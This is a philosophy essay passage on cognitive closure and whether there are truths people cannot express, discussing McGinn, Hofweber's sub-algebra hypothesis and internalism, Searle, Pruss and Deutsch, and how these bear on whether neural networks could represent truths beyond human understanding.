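In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn says he thinks humans can never solve that problem. He calls a kind of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp it. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat can't, and humans can grasp things that a monkey can't, such as electrons. McGinn also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never think of atoms, so the physical world would always baffle it, although it might sense that there was something to explain.

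McGinn is sure that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness, but he doubts that we can ever form a concept of that property. Looking inward shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. He also argues that a full theory of this dependence would let us understand what a bat experiences when it finds its way by echoes, and he thinks people can't conceive of that experience.

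Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that McGinn runs together two meanings of "understand". One is having a true theory. The other is having an intuitive grasp of a theory, which may be false. Someone can understand Ptolemy's astronomy perfectly even though the Sun does not go around the Earth. The distinction gives four possibilities:

| | People can grasp a theory intuitively | People cannot grasp the true theory intuitively |
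|---|---|---|
| **People can produce the true theory** | Ordinary scientific success | A true theory that baffles everyone |
| **People cannot produce the true theory** | At best, they understand a false one | Closed in both senses |

McGinn thinks that philosophers who claim to have explained consciousness already have only understood a false theory.

Vlerick and Boudry say McGinn overlooks the possibility of a true theory that baffles everyone. McGinn's evidence is that "the head spins" when we consider the problem and we can't think of a model that would solve it. This might show that people could never find the answer intuitive, but it doesn't show that they could never write it down. Quantum mechanics is a possible example, since physicists use it to make accurate predictions without agreeing on what it implies about the world. A proof that a computer has checked but no mathematician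 can follow would be similar.

If McGinn answered that his definition of closure already requires a grasp of the theory, closure would be a limit on understanding, and a truth can be expressible without being easy to understand. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, adds that the thesis is an intuition and not a proper argument, as McGinn acknowledges. The history of science is also a reason for caution. McGinn notes that John Locke now appears to have been wrong to think the true science of matter would always be beyond us.

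### Why would nobody notice them?

If there are inexpressible truths, it is odd that nobody seems to run into one. We might expect someone to open a door, see something that no human concept fits, and be able to say only "wow", or scientists to discover that the answer to a question is beyond human thought. Hofweber points out that a creature that could represent only things whose English names begin with "b" would run into its limits all the time.

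He explains our different situation with what he calls the sub-algebra hypothesis. Imagine that the whole numbers, positive and negative, could think and talk about one another, and could add, subtract and multiply. Every result would be another whole number, so they would naturally conclude that nothing else existed, although infinitely many fractions lie between any two of them. If they had a name for ½, they could reach ¾ and ⅝, but never ⅓. If they could also divide, they could reach every fraction.

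Hofweber suggests that the truths we can express may be like the whole numbers, which form a sub-algebra of the fractions because adding, subtracting or multiplying them always gives another whole number. On this view, if we can represent an event, we can also represent its cause, and if we can represent a fact, we can also represent its explanation. Ordinary questions would then never take us beyond what we can express. He writes in *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis*, on the Blog of the APA, that we might be surrounded by facts we can't think or state while it seems to us that we can represent everything.

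On this hypothesis, our everyday beliefs could be correct, but we could go wrong on questions about reality as a whole, such as whether everything is material. We might say yes because everything we can represent is material, just as someone who could represent only whole numbers would conclude that every number is whole. Hofweber therefore recommends modesty about the largest questions in metaphysics, but not about ordinary questions such as why the sky is blue.

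The analogy depends on the limited language of Hofweber's imagined speaking numbers, which lacks variables and words such as "every" and "some". With these, they could ask which number gives 1 when doubled, and notice that none of them does. Mathematicians have extended the number system by taking such questions seriously, for instance by introducing a number whose square is −1. Human languages have the words that Hofweber's numbers lack, which may make our own limits easier to discover. Even with those words, though, the numbers might just conclude that the question has no answer.

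The hypothesis also makes it harder to argue that a network uses inexpressible truths. A network's answer is an event people can describe, so if the hypothesis is right, they should also be able to express what caused that answer and why it was correct. A network that succeeded because of a truth nobody could state would be like the room behind Hofweber's door. Anyone who thinks such networks exist needs another explanation for why people had never come across inexpressible truths before.

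### What "every fact" means

Hofweber rejects his own four arguments because he thinks they wrongly assume that facts are things that exist independently of us, so that our sentences might pick out some and miss others. He calls this view externalism. On his alternative, internalism, talk about facts does not refer to things at all.

His case starts from ordinary English. If I need an assistant, it follows that I need something, even if there is no particular person I need. Hofweber's daughter wants a unicorn, so she wants something, although there are no unicorns. In sentences like these, "something" does not pick out an object. It generalises over the ways of completing the sentence:

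I need something = I need an assistant, or I need a holiday, or I need a unicorn, or …

The list continues through every suitable phrase in the language. "Everything" works in the same way, with "and" in place of "or".

Hofweber (2021), in *Why Our Natural Languages Are Ideal Languages for Metaphysics*, applies this to facts. We usually state a fact with a clause, such as "that snow is white", and clauses do not behave like names. For example, fearing that your mother will find out is different from fearing the fact that she will find out, which would be a phobia of a fact. If these clauses don't name anything, then "every fact" generalises over sentences:

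Every fact is expressible = if it is a fact that snow is white, people can express that snow is white, and if it is a fact that grass is green, people can express that grass is green, and …

Each part of this list is true, because it contains a sentence that expresses the fact in question. The whole list is therefore true, and every fact can be expressed.

The full version also has to cover sentences such as "it is pink", which people can say about an object that has no name. Hofweber therefore includes sentences with blanks that any object can fill. This answers the counting argument, because the single sentence "x is a real number" covers every real number.

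Internalism also answers the other three arguments. Evolution may have fixed how we think, but that would not leave any facts we could not represent. The match between facts and what we can express would need no special explanation, because the two were never independent. Superior beings could have better technology than ours, but they could not represent more facts. Any inscription of theirs that could not be translated into our language even in principle would have no content. Davidson reached a similar conclusion from his theory of meaning, whereas Hofweber relies on how people talk about facts.

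If internalism is right, the strongest reading is false for every possible network, and researchers could establish this without examining any of them. Any internal state would either have content that people could in principle express or lack the kind of content that thoughts and sentences have.

### Is this a trick?

Hofweber knows that the argument may look like "a cheap trick". He compares it with the claim of a man who says he owns everything, but who has restricted "everything" to mean only his own belongings. Hofweber says internalism describes what everyone already means by "every fact", without restricting it. Whether that description is correct is largely an empirical question about language, and philosophers of language still disagree.

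He also denies that people create the world by talking about it. Electrons would have existed without us, and whether a particular claim about them is true does not generally depend on us. But he argues that the range of claims that could be true or false does depend on us, a view he calls conceptual idealism.

An opponent can object that the same argument would work for people with obvious limits. Suppose one of Nagel's nine-year-olds wonders whether there are facts that none of them could understand. We know there are. But if "every fact" in their language generalises only over sentences they could understand, the others could use Hofweber's argument to conclude that there are none. Hofweber could reply that they use "fact" in a different sense from ours, but superior beings could then say the same about us.

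Hofweber considers the suggestion that such beings might have facts* and truth*, which go beyond facts and truth as we understand them. He replies that our inquiries aim at truth, and that it could never be rational for us to aim at truth* instead. This defends the sentence "every fact is expressible", but it won't satisfy someone who wants to know whether a greater mind could grasp something about the world that we can't. If speakers of a very limited language could prove the same sentence, its truth is not a good measure of how much a language can describe.

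Filcheva (2017), in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, also rejects inexpressible truths, but without accepting idealism. She argues that reality is a single whole, so it must be possible to combine all true descriptions of it. If aliens had truths that we could never express, she thinks we could not make sense of the idea that they shared one reality with us. An opponent could reply that the aliens might be able to combine the two descriptions even if we could not. Filcheva still allows that the question of why anything exists may have an ineffable answer, which people could grasp only through a kind of insight that has no sentence-like content.

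### Can people say whatever they can mean?

John Searle proposed in *Speech Acts* (1969) that whatever a speaker can mean can be said. He called this the principle of expressibility. If a language lacks the words, its speakers can add them. Searle did not claim that listeners would always understand the result, or that words could produce every poetic or emotional effect. In the 1970s, Jerrold Katz made the stronger claim that every natural language has a sentence for every proposition, which he thought set human languages apart from animal communication.

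Pruss (2025), in *The unthinkable and the ineffable*, gives a quick argument for a principle like Searle's. If Alice is thinking about exactly one fact, we can stipulate that "Xyzzies" is a sentence that states it. The argument could fail for a fact that nobody can think about on its own. Perhaps only God can think a certain fact, and God always thinks of all its consequences too, so we could not specify which of these thoughts "Xyzzies" should express. Pruss thinks human thoughts are probably never like this, which would mean that people can say anything they can think.

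He adds that a definition is not enough to explain some new words. Mathematicians can define "continuous" using older words such as "limit", but other words may require someone to point at something outside language. People might therefore need to see or handle an example before they can express some new thoughts.

These principles concern the gap between thinking and speaking, so they don't show that people can think every truth. Katz's principle would rule out inexpressible truths if it covered every proposition, including those beyond human thought. But anyone who believes in inexpressible truths would reject that broad version for that reason, and the counting argument would directly challenge it.

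### Can people explain anything that has an explanation?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. He bases this on the idea that a small improvement in a system can suddenly remove its limits. Tally marks become impractical for large numbers, but ten digits and a rule about their positions are enough to write any whole number. Computers crossed a similar threshold when they became universal, meaning that they could run any program that another ordinary computer can run, given enough time and memory.

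Deutsch thinks people have crossed such a threshold in their ability to create explanations. If an alien's thinking is a kind of computation, people with enough time and memory could carry it out too. The alien might be much faster, but that would be a difference in resources. Deutsch also compares belief in a world beyond human explanation with belief in the supernatural. McGinn would reject the comparison, because he thinks the property that explains consciousness is entirely natural and only our concepts fall short.

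A more serious difficulty is that someone can carry out a computation without understanding it. Searle made this point in 1980 by imagining a person in a room who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The person's answers make sense to Chinese speakers, but the person understands none of them. Similarly, people might work through an alien's reasoning step by step and reach the right conclusion without knowing what it meant.

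Deutsch's supporters can reply that people would not have to follow the steps blindly, because they could also experiment on the program, guess what its parts do and test their guesses, as researchers did with the modular addition network. This is a good reason to keep trying to understand such programs, but it does not guarantee success. The mathematical results about universal computers concern which calculations a machine can perform and don't prove that a person could understand every calculation.

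The honeybee analogy depends on whether Deutsch is right about the threshold. A bee can't learn a general language or follow an arbitrary program, while people can do both. If these abilities are enough to understand anything that another mind understands, a network could hold more than people can take in, but only because people lack the time and memory. If these abilities are not enough, people could fail to grasp a truth that a network represents, even though they could reproduce every step of its calculation, since it runs on an ordinary computer.
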